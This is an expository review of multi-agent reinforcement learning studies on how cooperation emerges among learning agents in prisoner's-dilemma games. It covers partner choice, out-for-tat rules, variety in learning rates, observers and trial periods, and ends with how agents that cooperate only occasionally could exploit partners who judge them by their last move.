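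Exploration is often not random in the way the third premise requires. Under Boltzmann exploration, an agent tries an action less often the lower it rates that action. Designers also commonly reduce exploration as training goes on. If partners become willing to reciprocate only late in a run, they may have hardly any cooperative moves to reciprocate. In the evolutionary models, by contrast, mutation continues at the same rate however badly cooperators have been doing. Bauer, West and colleagues, in *Mutation-bias learning*, build a counterpart of that steady mutation into the learning rule, so they can use results from evolutionary theory to prove that learning converges. With language models, new behaviour may come from a model that rewrites prompts, and this rewriting need not be random.

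Initialisation, the choice of each agent's starting parameters, can supply variety before training begins. If a designer starts 1,000 agents from different random parameters, a few may be cooperative, and these correspond to the first mutants. If all the agents start with the same parameters, any differences have to arise during training. The starting parameters can also affect which outcome the agents reach. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem*, studied a wide range of learning rules, including the replicator equation, in repeated games where players have limited memory. Many different outcomes each attract the learners that start close enough to them. Learners that start near mutual defection may therefore stay there, even if a cooperative outcome would be just as stable once they reached it.

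A softmax policy never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so cooperation can't disappear completely, whereas it can in a finite population of copiers. This may not help much in practice, because an agent that cooperates with a probability of one in a million would need a million rounds on average to try it once.

Of the learning methods for a single agent, evolution strategies come closest to real mutation. They vary the parameters, so a more cooperative variant stays more cooperative for its whole episode, and its score includes the consequences. They still fit the premise only partly, because the variants are usually small changes to one central set of parameters and no variant survives as a separate lineage. If the central policy always defects, its variants will mostly defect just slightly less often, and tit-for-tat may be many steps away.

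### An experiment with rare partners

*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2021) compared an evolution strategy with policy gradient when willing partners were rare. One agent had to learn to choose a partner for a joint task. At each step it met a potential partner, and the two announced how much they would invest. If both accepted, they carried out the task and the episode ended; otherwise, the agent got nothing and met someone else.

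An agent that invested x with a partner that invested y scored

5x + 5y − x²/2.

Whatever its partner does, an agent does best for itself by investing 5, so investing more is cooperation that lowers its own payoff. Unwilling partners invested nothing and refused every agent. Willing partners invested between 0 and 15, and each accepted only agents that invested at least as much as it did. The best policy was therefore to invest 10 and wait for a partner that also invested 10, for a score of 50.

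Ecoffet and colleagues compared an evolution strategy called CMA-ES with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. They gave PPO either a small network, with three units in its hidden layer, or a large one, with two hidden layers of 256 units each. Every condition had 24 runs of 200,000 episodes. When all partners were willing, the three learners did about equally well, with median final scores between 45.6 and 47.6. When only 10% were willing, they drew apart:

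| Learner | Average score when 10% of partners were willing (maximum 50) |
|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 46.2 |
| Policy gradient, large network | 35.7 |
| Policy gradient, small network | 24.9 |

Many of the small-network agents had learned to accept any willing partner. Under the payoff formula, such an agent can average a payoff of at most about 28, by investing 7.5. The evolution strategy's agents invested close to 10 and turned down partners that offered much less.

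Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the gap to how each method uses experience. The evolution strategy gives a variant one score for a whole episode, so it doesn't matter whether a willing partner appears at the fifth step or the fiftieth. PPO learned from batches of 4,000 steps. When 10% of partners were willing, about 3,600 of those steps brought no reward whatever the agent did, so PPO learned little from them about how to improve.

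The evolution strategy succeeded, but it needed more encounters when willing partners were rarer. Ecoffet and colleagues made the maximum episode ten times longer when partners were ten times rarer, so that an agent could still expect to meet up to 100 of them. A variant's score therefore meant much the same as before, but took about ten times as many encounters to obtain. If each encounter takes time or money, rarity makes training slower or more expensive for an evolution strategy too. With episodes of the original length, its scores would have been less reliable.

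Ecoffet and colleagues also distinguish rare events from sparse rewards. In their task, willing partners kept appearing regardless of how the agent behaved. Sparse rewards depend on the agent's own behaviour and may never come. A population that has learned to defect is closer to the sparse-reward case, since an agent can't discover that its partners would reciprocate until it cooperates with them.

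The experiment is therefore about learning to find cooperators that already exist. Only one agent learned, and its partners followed fixed rules, so a good policy could not spread and the partners could not learn to exploit it. In later work, all the agents learn. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* studies how very large populations change when their members learn. In Russell and colleagues' model, every agent learns by policy gradient, and a partnership continues only if both partners cooperate. The number of willing partners an agent can find then depends on what the other agents have learned.

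## Why cooperation among learners depends on variety in the population

Leaving a defector only helps if the next partner is more likely to cooperate. If all agents cooperate equally often, switching partners doesn't help. When every agent is learning, the benefit of leaving depends on how much the agents have come to differ. Russell and colleagues worked out how much policy-gradient learners must differ before partner choice gives them a reason to cooperate.

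### How leaving rewards a cooperative move

Each agent in the model cooperates with a single probability x and learns from episodes of H rounds, crediting each move with the rewards from that round onwards. Its first partner is a random member of the population. The out-for-tat rule here keeps a pair together only if both cooperated; otherwise, the agent gets a new random partner. This rule is fixed, so agents learn how often to cooperate but not when to leave.

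Take an episode of two rounds. Let m be the population's average chance of cooperating, and let y be the first partner's chance.

- If the learner defects, the pair splits up, and the next partner cooperates with probability m on average.
- If the learner cooperates, its partner does too with probability y. They then stay together, and the partner again cooperates with probability y. Otherwise they split up, and the next partner cooperates with probability m on average.

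After cooperating, the learner's second partner therefore cooperates with probability y² + (1 − y)m. Averaged over all possible first partners, this is m plus the average of y² minus m². The average of y² minus m² is the population variance, Var. Cooperating in the first round thus costs c and brings in an extra b × Var in the second. Cooperating in the second round also costs c but brings nothing, because the episode ends. Adding up the two rounds, learning raises cooperation if

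b × Var > 2c.

Russell and colleagues use b = 3 and c = 0.1, so cooperation is far cheaper than in the running example. The variance has to be above 0.067. If a share p of the population nearly always cooperates and the rest nearly never do, the variance is about p(1 − p):

| Share that nearly always cooperates | Variance | Gain from a better partner (b × Var) | Cost of cooperating twice (2c) |
|---|---|---|---|
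| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The gain exceeds the cost when p is between about 7.2% and 92.8%. If every agent instead cooperates at the same rate, whether 5% or 50%, the variance is zero and partner choice gives no gain.

The variance of a probability can't be larger than 1/4, so two-round episodes can favour cooperation only if b is more than 8 times c. (Russell and colleagues say 4 times, but their condition implies 8.) At b = 3 and c = 1, two-round episodes can't favour cooperation, however varied the population is.

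In a split population, the same condition decides whether cooperators earn more than defectors. Over two rounds, cooperators give up 2c more than defectors but receive b × p(1 − p) more, because some of them have kept a good partner. So copiers and learners would both start to become more cooperative at 7.2%, although at very different speeds.

### Longer episodes, and a rule that works in reverse

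In a longer episode, only the last cooperative move is certain to bring nothing back. Russell and colleagues show that, when b × Var is above c, the total gain from cooperating is at least

(H − 1)(b × Var − c) − c.

This is positive if b × Var is above cH/(H − 1). That threshold is 2c for two rounds, 1.11c for ten, and close to c for very long episodes. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, going from two rounds to ten lowers the share of cooperators needed from 7.2% to 3.9%.

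The formula counts only the improvement in the next round, and a good partner can stay longer. But the learner must keep cooperating too, so each further round multiplies the gain by the learner's own x. An agent that cooperates 5% of the time gains less than a twentieth as much two rounds later as one round later.

Agents that copy others and agents that learn from their own moves can respond differently to the same population. Take b = 3, c = 1 and ten-round episodes, in a population where 20% always cooperate and the rest almost always defect. The cooperators find each other and stay together, and they average 0.33 per round more than the defectors, so a defector that compared payoffs would copy them. But a defector that learns from its own moves and tries cooperating once loses 1 and gains 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 in the next round. It then usually defects, which ends the partnership, so it learns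 to keep defecting. For an agent that hardly ever cooperates, b has to be more than 4 times c before a cooperative move can raise its total payoff, however long the episodes.

Russell and colleagues also tried keeping a pair together only if both defected, a rule nobody would choose for themselves. Over two rounds it works exactly as well as out-for-tat. A learner that cooperates always gets a new partner, who is average. One that defects sometimes keeps a partner who also defected, so its next partner is worse than average, again by the variance. The two rules work equally well because a learner responds only to the difference between the partners it gets after cooperating and after defecting, and out-for-tat improves the first by as much as the reverse rule worsens the second.

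Agents in this model can't retaliate, so if pairs always stay together or always split up, the learner's move has no effect on how its next partner behaves. Cooperating then loses c every round, and on average the population moves to full defection from any starting point.

### Why the average falls short of full cooperation

Variety also limits how far cooperation can rise. Suppose 10% of agents nearly always cooperate, so the condition holds and the others begin to cooperate more. The variance shrinks as the others become more like the cooperators. By the time they cooperate 14% of the time, the variance has fallen to 0.067 and their cooperation stops rising. The whole population then cooperates about 23% of the time. If half the agents start as cooperators, the others stop at 48%, for an overall 74%. Russell and colleagues prove that in two-round episodes, average cooperation always rises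 and then stops short of 100% if the variance is high enough at the start.

Even that limited rise can be too slow to matter. Policy gradient learns slowly about actions the agent rarely takes. In the first example, an agent that starts out cooperating 0.1% of the time would need more than 700,000 episodes to reach 10% at a learning rate of 0.01. In Russell and colleagues' simulations, each agent learned from about 5,000 episodes.

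### How luck creates variety

Russell and colleagues averaged 30 runs of these simulations, each with 1,000 agents. Episodes lasted two rounds, with b = 3, c = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01. In the main set, the agents' initial chances of cooperating followed a Beta(2,2) distribution, with most near 50%. When pairs always stayed together or always split up, defection took over. Under out-for-tat and under the reverse rule, the population divided into one cluster of agents that nearly always cooperated and another that nearly always defected.

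The cooperative cluster is surprising at first sight, because cooperation should have fallen. Beta(2,2) has a variance of 0.05, so b × Var is 0.15, which is less than 2c.

But the condition describes what happens on average and leaves out luck. Suppose two agents both cooperate half the time. One happens to cooperate when its partners do, gets a large reward and becomes more cooperative. The other happens to defect when its partners cooperate, and becomes less cooperative. In this way, even agents that start out identical come to differ in how often they cooperate. Average cooperation is pushed down until the variance passes 0.067, and up after that. A rough calculation from the noise terms in Russell and colleagues' equations suggests that the variance would pass this level within a few hundred episodes per agent, before average cooperation had fallen by one percentage point.

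Russell and colleagues give this explanation for populations that start with every agent at exactly 50%, and it probably also holds for the Beta(2,2) start. Luck alone would not be enough, because agents in the always-stay and always-switch runs also had lucky and unlucky episodes but still ended up defecting.

A higher learning rate increases the effect of luck. With a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01, an agent needs ten times as many episodes to move equally far on average. Good and bad luck cancel out more over those extra episodes, so the random scatter in its preferences is about a third as large. When all agents began at 50%, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cooperative cluster. So a population can start without variance if learning is noisy enough to create it.

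All the starting populations that Russell and colleagues report cooperated half the time on average. If every agent instead started out cooperating 5% of the time, luck would at first create variance among them more than 1,000 times more slowly, according to the same equations. This is partly because policy gradient is slow to change the probability of rare actions. It also changes a policy in proportion to the reward, and rewards are low when nearly every agent defects. Longer episodes would help, as would reducing the reward an agent gives up by cooperating, but a uniform population that almost always defects could stay that way for a very long time.

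### Fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners that couldn't choose partners but could reciprocate. Each agent adjusted its reciprocity, the chance that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and its forgiveness, the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. Both stayed between 0.1% and 99.9%, so there were always a few mistakes. At each step, every agent played an endless repeated game against everyone before adjusting. The population ended at always-defect when all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, but close to generous tit-for-tat when the rates varied evenly between 0.01 and 0.39.

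What an agent gains by cooperating depends on how strongly its partner responds. Let d be the partner's reciprocity minus its forgiveness. If the agent cooperates in 10 more rounds out of 100, the partner cooperates in 10d more. The agent pays c for each of its own extra cooperative moves and gets b for each of the partner's, so cooperating more pays off if

d > c/b.

In these runs b was twice c, so d had to be above 0.5. Tit-for-tat has a d of nearly 1, while always-defect and always-cooperate have a d of 0 because neither responds to what the partner does.

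Strategies start out evenly spread over all combinations, so about one agent in eight has a d above 0.5, but the average d is 0. Against such a population, every agent gains by cooperating less. All of them begin to lower both their numbers, and fast learners soon defect almost all the time.

The slow learners are then mostly among defectors. Forgiving a defector lowers an agent's payoff by c nearly every time, but being willing to return cooperation lowers it very little, since defectors hardly ever cooperate. Against a population of pure defectors, an agent's forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as its reciprocity. A slow learner that started with high reciprocity, and has not yet lost much of it, therefore ends up close to tit-for-tat. When all agents learn at the same rate, no such group stays behind. They reach the same unforgiving stage with a higher average reciprocity than a varied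 population, but the most reciprocal of them are less reciprocal than the varied population's slow learners.

At that stage, no agent forgives and hardly any cooperate, yet populations with varied learning rates go on to cooperate and those with equal rates go on to defect. Wolfe and Plotkin switched the learning rates at this point to see whether they still mattered. Populations that started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after all their agents were given the same, sufficiently low rate. Populations that started with equal rates still ended in defection after their agents were given varied rates. Varied rates help because they preserve some very reciprocal agents through the initial collapse.

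The number of such agents needed depends on how the others change their strategies. Suppose everyone is either a tit-for-tat player or a defector and nobody forgives. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, a defector gains from becoming slightly more reciprocal only if tit-for-tat players make up more than a third of the population. In the same game, tit-for-tat would outscore always-defect from a share of about 0.2%, so agents that copy higher-scoring strategies would start switching to it at a much lower share. A copier takes over the whole strategy, including the long runs of cooperation it makes possible. A gradient learner makes only a small change, and a defector that becomes slightly more reciprocal still gets almost none of that cooperation. The threshold for gradient learners falls once tit-for-tat players begin to forgive, because defectors then meet more cooperation that they can return.

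The simulation roughly followed this order. The most reciprocal agents became more forgiving first, since forgiveness lets two of them recover from mistakes, and the defectors followed. By step 5,800, every agent had reached the maximum reciprocity, and average forgiveness was 41%. As average forgiveness approached 50%, a few agents began to exploit the others by reciprocating less. The rest responded by forgiving less, most of the exploiters returned to cooperation, and the swings became smaller. When b = 2c, generous tit-for-tat has a forgiveness level of 50%, at which a partner earns the same whatever it does.

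### Recovering from a disturbance

A population that reaches generous tit-for-tat can still leave it. Wolfe and Plotkin started 250 agents at exactly this strategy and raised everyone's forgiveness by one millionth. With equal learning rates, the population collapsed into defection. Every agent's reciprocity, d, was now just below c/b, so each gained by cooperating less, and because they all did so together, no one was left worth cooperating with. With varied rates, the population also left generous tit-for-tat at first, but the slow learners kept their high reciprocity and the others returned to the strategy.

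They then ran 500 simulations for each kind of population, disturbing random groups of agents in random directions. Every agent returned to full reciprocity in all the simulations with varied rates, while no agent did in any of those with equal rates.

Varied rates secure cooperation only in some games. Wolfe and Plotkin tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 with different benefits and different amounts of variation. If the benefit was too low, no amount of variation helped. Over a range of intermediate benefits, populations cooperated only if their rates varied enough. Under the same conditions, some populations of 10 cooperated and others didn't. In populations of 1,000, nearly all runs with the same settings had the same outcome, because chance differences between their starting mixtures were small.

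### Random learning in pairs and in populations

Agents can also come to differ by chance, even when they all learn equally fast. Wolfe and Plotkin gave every agent the same learning rate but added a small random change to each update. The population then settled near generous tit-for-tat instead of at always-defect.

The same idea failed for two agents that played only each other. Of 1,000 such pairs, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240. The other 1.1% kept cooperating almost fully, and all of them had started out cooperating 43% to 87% of the time. The pairs had a lower learning rate and smaller random changes than the population, so the comparison isn't exact. A plausible reason for the difference is that if one agent in a pair drifts towards defection, its partner has nobody else to learn from, whereas a large population is likely to contain some reciprocal agents at any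 time.

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, had earlier found a similar contrast without adding noise or varying the learning rate. Their agents could respond to their own last move as well as the partner's, and each game lasted 10,000 rounds on average. After every game, both players adjusted their strategies in the direction that would have raised their own payoff against that partner. Each player's payoff per round was 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

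In one version, McAvoy and colleagues sorted 1,000 agents into 500 fixed pairs. A few pairs learned to cooperate, but the average payoff ended only slightly above 1. In the other version, the agents got new random partners after every game. Their average payoff fell at first, as cooperation did in Wolfe and Plotkin's runs, and then rose to 3, by which time every agent had learned to cooperate.

Changing partners also helped in a second game, where cooperating every time was not the best outcome. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 3, but two players who took turns exploiting each other averaged 4. Fixed pairs again mostly defected, while the fully mixed population learned to take turns. Results in the first game were similar when agents tried a random nearby strategy and kept it if it did better against the current partner, instead of calculating the exact direction of greatest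 improvement.

McAvoy and colleagues found that small groups, where each agent had only a few possible partners, could fail to reach the best payoff, and that no simple minimum size guaranteed it. In large populations, however, the number of learning steps each agent needed did not keep growing with population size.

McAvoy and colleagues gave all their agents the same learning rate, a condition that led to defection in Wolfe and Plotkin's main model. The most likely explanation for the different outcome is how the agents met. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, everyone learns from the whole population at once, so two agents with the same strategy and learning rate always change in the same way. With random partners, one may meet a defector and the other a reciprocator, and their strategies then diverge. Wolfe and Plotkin suggest that learning from a small sample of opponents could supply useful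 noise, but they did not test this. The two models also differ in their payoffs and in which strategies agents can learn.

### When two learners are enough

Pairs don't always fail to cooperate. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two agents that used a close relative of Q-learning. Each agent saw what both had done in the previous round, weighted future rewards heavily and used ε-greedy exploration. One of the two games studied had the payoffs of a donation game in which the benefit was five times the cost.

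Such a pair can settle into one of three patterns: both agents always defect, both play grim trigger (which here means cooperating only if both cooperated in the previous round), or both play win-stay, lose-shift. Only win-stay, lose-shift reliably sustains cooperation, because after one accidental defection both agents defect once and then cooperate again. Under grim trigger, they keep defecting until both happen to cooperate in the same round.

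Barfuss and Meylahn tested the effect of luck by first removing it, letting the agents update from exact averages as if each had unlimited experience of the other's current behaviour. From random starting estimates, at most 40% to 50% of pairs then learned win-stay, lose-shift, and only if the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. They then let the agents learn from batches of a few thousand rounds of real play. With suitable settings, over 80% of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift, and in some cases nearly all did.

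Their explanation is that chance can move a pair out of any of the three patterns, but win-stay, lose-shift is the hardest to leave. The share of pairs playing it kept growing, while the shares playing the other two rose at first and then fell. Some pairs that had settled into mutual defection therefore seem to have left it later. This took around 100,000 rounds when agents updated in batches and around a million when they updated after every round.

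Noise may have helped these pairs, but not Wolfe and Plotkin's, because the learners were different. An agent that sees only its partner's last move can't play win-stay, lose-shift, because that strategy also depends on the agent's own last move. Under ε-greedy learning, a small change in an agent's estimates can also switch it from nearly always defecting to nearly always cooperating, whereas a small random change to one of Wolfe and Plotkin's agents makes it only slightly more or less cooperative.

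### Different sources of variety

| Model | Whom an agent learns from | What makes agents differ or change course | Result | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | One partner at a time, kept only if both cooperate | Different starting policies, and luck | A cluster of cooperators beside a cluster of defectors | No reason to cooperate |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | Everyone at once | Varied learning rates, or random changes to strategies | Close to generous tit-for-tat | Always-defect |
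| McAvoy and colleagues | A new random partner each game | Different starting strategies and different partners | Full cooperation | Mostly defection in fixed pairs |
| Barfuss and Meylahn | The same partner throughout | Luck in what each agent experiences | Win-stay, lose-shift in over 80% of pairs | Win-stay, lose-shift in at most half |

In all four models, a selfish learner has a reason to cooperate only if doing so makes others cooperate more with it later. For Wolfe and Plotkin's agents, this increase comes from a partner's response, d. For Russell and colleagues' agents, it comes from keeping a better partner, and the size of the increase is the variance. Both conditions for cooperation resemble rb > c, but they measure the effect of an agent's own behaviour instead of comparing cooperators with defectors.

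Cooperation depends on variety for different reasons in different models. When agents choose their partners, it depends on the others continuing to differ. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, the population needs variety mainly to get through the early collapse. After that, the agents can all adopt nearly the same strategy and still cooperate, because each responds to what the other does. They need variety again only if something disturbs the population.

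None of these populations started with rare cooperation. Russell and colleagues' agents cooperated half the time on average, and the other three models began with strategies or estimates drawn at random from a wide range. Cooperation did become rare during Wolfe and Plotkin's runs, but it recovered through agents that had been reciprocal from the beginning. As they point out, varied learning rates can't create high reciprocity where none exists. If all their agents started as defectors, some other process would have to produce the first reciprocal agents.

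## Experiments in which agents learn whom to play with

The policy-gradient learners that could change partners followed a fixed rule for leaving them and learned only how often to cooperate. In another series of simulations, agents learned whom to play with as well as how to play. They received no direct reward for choosing well or for cooperating, so they had to learn the value of a good partner from the games that followed.

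### Picking a partner

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained populations of Q-learners. In every round, each agent sees every other agent's last move and picks a partner, who can't refuse. The two then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. These are the payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each.

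Each agent has one small neural network for picking partners and another for playing. The playing network's only input is the partner's last move, so an agent can learn four strategies: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, and reverse tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of what the partner last did. Agents explore by making a random move 5% of the time and picking a random partner 10% of the time.

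On average over 14 runs, the populations went through four phases. For about the first 2,500 episodes, agents had not learned whom to pick, and nearly all of them learned to defect. They then became better at picking agents that had just cooperated, but defected against them. Mutual defection fell steeply and exploitation replaced it.

From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell too, because agents learned to defect against partners who had defected last time. Tit-for-tat spread, and by episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was the most common outcome. By then, 90% of the agents picked as partners had cooperated in their last game. After about 15,000 episodes, a clear majority of games ended in mutual cooperation and the populations had mostly stabilised.

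When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate.

### Why being picked helps a few cooperators

Anastassacos and colleagues explain the turn towards cooperation partly by how often cooperators play. Everyone looks for them, so they play more games than defectors and have more chances to earn something. To see how much this can matter, consider a simplified case in which 2 of 20 agents always cooperate, the other 18 always defect, and nobody explores.

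| How agents get partners | Cooperator's total per round | Defector's total per round |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Everyone picks a cooperator | 6 | 4 |

In the second case, the two cooperators pick each other, so each gets 3 from the game it chose and 3 from the game the other chose. Nine defectors also pick each cooperator, but those games add 0 to its payoff. Each defector gets only the 4 from the cooperator it picks, because no one picks a defector.

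The advantage depends on the 1 added to every payoff. Without it, a cooperator would lose 1 to each of the nine defectors and get −5 per round, compared with 3 for a defector. Adding a constant makes no difference when everyone plays equally often, but here it means that being picked often helps a cooperator instead of hurting it. The cooperators also need each other, because a lone cooperator picked by all 19 defectors would get 3 only when one of them cooperated while exploring, for a total of about 1.5 per round.

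These totals compare different agents, but each agent learns only from its own games. When agents choose their partners, an agent can also gain from cooperating in its own games. Cooperating lowers its immediate payoff by 1 but makes others more likely to pick it in the next round, and some of them may cooperate. The agents value future rewards almost as much as immediate ones, so they can learn to credit the earlier move with these later gains. Under random matching, cooperating doesn't affect whom an agent meets.

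The simulations fit this only roughly. In a run that Anastassacos and colleagues examine in detail, at about episode 2,500, other agents chose the always-cooperate agents as partners far more often than anyone else, but the always-cooperate agents earned about the same as the rest. That was enough for them to survive, and their number stayed fairly steady from then on. Their earnings rose once others learned to retaliate against defectors.

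Populations that explored more went through the phases faster but ended up cooperating less, while those that explored less did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. While most agents defect, exploration occasionally rewards a cooperator. Once most agents cooperate, it causes defections, and tit-for-tat agents retaliate.

### Learning when to leave

Agents that can pick any partner without consent, and can see each candidate's last move, have a lot of freedom in choosing partners. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, gave agents much less. Their agents can only stay with a partner or leave, and if either one leaves, both get a random new partner from among the other agents without one. Agents still see a new partner's last move, even though it was against somebody else.

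Leung and Turrini trained 20 Q-learners with Boltzmann exploration, in episodes of 20 rounds. A lone defector gets 5 instead of the 4 in the earlier simulations, which makes exploiting a cooperator more tempting. Across 20 runs, agents first learned to defect and left their partners most of the time. Within about 3,000 episodes, many had learned either to stay with everyone or to follow out-for-tat, but most still defected. Mutual cooperation became more common than mutual defection only at around episode 20,000. Nearly 80% of agents were cooperating at episode 100,000, and the figure settled at about 85% in runs twice as long. Populations of 40 and 60 gave almost the same results.

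Agents learned out-for-tat, the rule of staying with cooperators and leaving defectors, before they learned to cooperate, because the rule also benefits defectors. A cooperative partner is worth keeping whether an agent means to cooperate with it or exploit it. An agent loses nothing by leaving a defector in this setup, because a new partner is always available for the next round.

Cooperators survived the early collapse by pairing with each other. In a run that Leung and Turrini show agent by agent, a few pairs were already cooperating in all 20 rounds by episode 100. Each of these agents earned 60, three times as much as agents in pairs that always defected. At episode 10,000, cooperative agents were still a minority that survived by keeping one another as partners. By episode 100,000, only two defectors were left.

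When agents were paired at random, without the option to leave, the population soon defected. When Leung and Turrini forced everyone to follow out-for-tat, cooperation rose much faster than when agents had to learn the rule, but it ended at a similar level, a little over 80%. Having to learn the rule therefore mainly delayed cooperation.

*To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) describes a larger simulation, with 1,000 agents on a network where each had about 30 neighbours. A random half started as cooperators and the rest as defectors. The agents used Q-learning only to decide which links to keep. They changed how they played by copying neighbours with higher payoffs, as in a fixed-trait model. When either side cut a link, one of the two got a new random neighbour.

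Defection prevailed when links were fixed, but when agents could revise their links often enough between copying steps, cooperation spread to the entire population, even when b was only twice c. More than 90% of agents learned out-for-tat within the first 200,000 of a million steps, whether or not cooperation later succeeded. Agents had to revise links often because defectors earned more at first, and others would otherwise copy them before cooperators had time to cut their links to defectors. Cutting these links took longer when agents had more neighbours. When agents were forced to use out-for-tat from the start, cooperation could succeed with slower revision of links, so having to learn the rule hindered cooperation on the network too.

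Where cooperation failed, some agents went back to staying with everyone, which Leung and colleagues call loyalty. Under the payoffs of their game, a defector linked to another defector gets 0 if it stays, and it does better by leaving only if it then finds a cooperator. When hardly anyone cooperates, leaving gains it almost nothing, so it has almost no reason to learn out-for-tat.

### Defecting against strangers

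In all of these simulations, agents know something about a partner before their first game together, so a defector's bad record follows it to its next partner. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed this information. Their agents see only what a partner does to them, but they can learn one rule for the first round with a partner and another for later rounds. The number of agents, the payoffs and the episode length are the same as in Leung and Turrini's simulation.

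Within 100 episodes, agents learned to defect in the first round. For later rounds, they eventually learned a mixture of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, and they either left partners who defected (out-for-tat) or stayed with everyone. Over 20 runs, cooperation reached about 75% after 5 million episodes. When agents could see a new partner's last move, it had reached nearly 80% after 100,000 episodes. With random partners, the population again learned to defect.

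These agents had in effect discovered the trial period of the fixed-trait models, in which partners defect at first and cooperate only if both stay. Nearly 70% of them defected in the first round and then either always stayed or stayed only if their partner had defected. Russell and colleagues explain that the second rule lets an agent exploit a cooperator, leave before the partner retaliates, and possibly find another one to exploit.

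A one-round trial shouldn't be quite enough to protect cooperation with these payoffs. Two agents who defect once and then cooperate earn 1 in the first round and 3 in each of the other 19, a total of 58. If every new partner followed the same trial rule, an agent that defected in the first round, exploited its partner in the second and then left would earn 1 and then 5 from each partner, or 60 over ten partners. Russell and colleagues note a related theoretical result, that no cooperative equilibrium exists for plans of this length if the only consequence of a deviation is that both players start again.

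Cooperation survived in the simulations because cooperative partners were hard to find. Once the cooperators had paired up, they stopped looking for partners, so an agent that left its partner usually met another defector.

A two-round trial would reduce the exploiter's average to 7/3 per round, below the 3 that cooperators get after the trial. So Russell and colleagues let agents learn separate rules for the first, second and later rounds. The agents learned to defect in the first two rounds and reciprocate afterwards, but cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. A longer trial adds rounds of defection. The agents also had more rules to learn, and partnerships often ended before the later rules applied.

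### Watching other agents' games

Choosing partners is a different problem when agents have no public record to consult. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues returned to the setting in which each agent picks a partner who can't refuse, with the same payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, but limited what agents could know about one another.

In the most restricted version, an agent remembers only each other agent's last move against it. With 30 agents, exploitation soon became the most common outcome, and fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. That share rose to more than 40% when the agent that was picked also learned from the meeting whether the other was worth picking. When agents could instead see everyone's true last move 30% of the time, mutual cooperation settled at around 85%.

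Leung and colleagues then added one observer to each game, a third agent chosen at random that remembers what both players did. Mutual cooperation began to rise steeply at about episode 12,500, and from episode 17,000 on it made up more than 90% of games, averaged over 20 runs.

Having one observer per game doubles the number of moves by others that an agent sees each round, from two to four on average. The agent sees two in its own games, one with a partner it chose and one with an agent that chose it, and two more in the game it observes. The observed moves come from agents all over the population, while an agent's own games tend to be with partners it already knows. Without observers, agents picked an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, and if one of those began to defect, they knew little about the alternatives. With observers, they picked 4.26. They also picked tit-for-tat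 players much more often, which helped those players survive and punish defectors.

With 50 agents and one observer per game, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, and a second observer brought it back above 90%. The rate at which agents get news of each other is a likely reason:

| Agents | Observers per game | Moves an agent observes per round, as a share of all other agents | Mutual cooperation |
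|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 7% | Over 90% |
| 50 | 1 | 4% | About 85% |
| 50 | 2 | 8% | Over 90% |

Leung and colleagues conclude that direct experience is not enough, particularly in large societies. Direct experience clearly fails at 30 agents. It is less certain that the failure depends on size, because they varied population size only with observers present and made the comparison without observers only at 30 agents.

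The exploration rate had much the same effect as in the first simulations of this kind. Halving the usual rate delayed the sharp rise in mutual cooperation from around episode 12,500 to around episode 25,000. Raising it to five times the usual rate made cooperation rise sooner but kept it below 80%, because more agents cooperated unconditionally, which left the population less able to resist defectors.

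### What a last move leaves out

An agent's last move is only a rough guide to its strategy. When a tit-for-tat agent defects against a defector, agents looking for cooperators avoid it in the next round. Anastassacos and colleagues found that this gave an advantage to always-cooperate agents, which never looked like defectors, while tit-for-tat agents were worse off for punishing defectors. Halfway through training, the unconditional cooperators earned the most, even though cooperation depended on other agents being less forgiving. The agents had learned to choose partners by a cue that was useful on average but led them to avoid some of the agents that kept defectors in check.

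Agents that choose partners by their last move are also easy to deceive. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that an agent could cooperate now and then to attract partners and exploit them afterwards. The agents in the simulations above could not learn to do this on purpose, because their moves could depend on what the partner last did, and in one case on how long the two had been together, but not on their own record. They therefore could not tell when their record needed repairing.

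A faker would not necessarily score higher than an honest cooperator. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, and that the faker alternates between defecting and cooperating. Against tit-for-tat partners who can see its last move, it gets 4 and 0 in turn, an average of 2. Against unconditional cooperators it gets 4 and 3, an average of 3.5. Honest cooperation brings 3, so the faker does better only if more than two-thirds of partners cooperate unconditionally. With private memories and a single observer, though, many partners would not know about the last defection, and the faker would do better than this calculation suggests.

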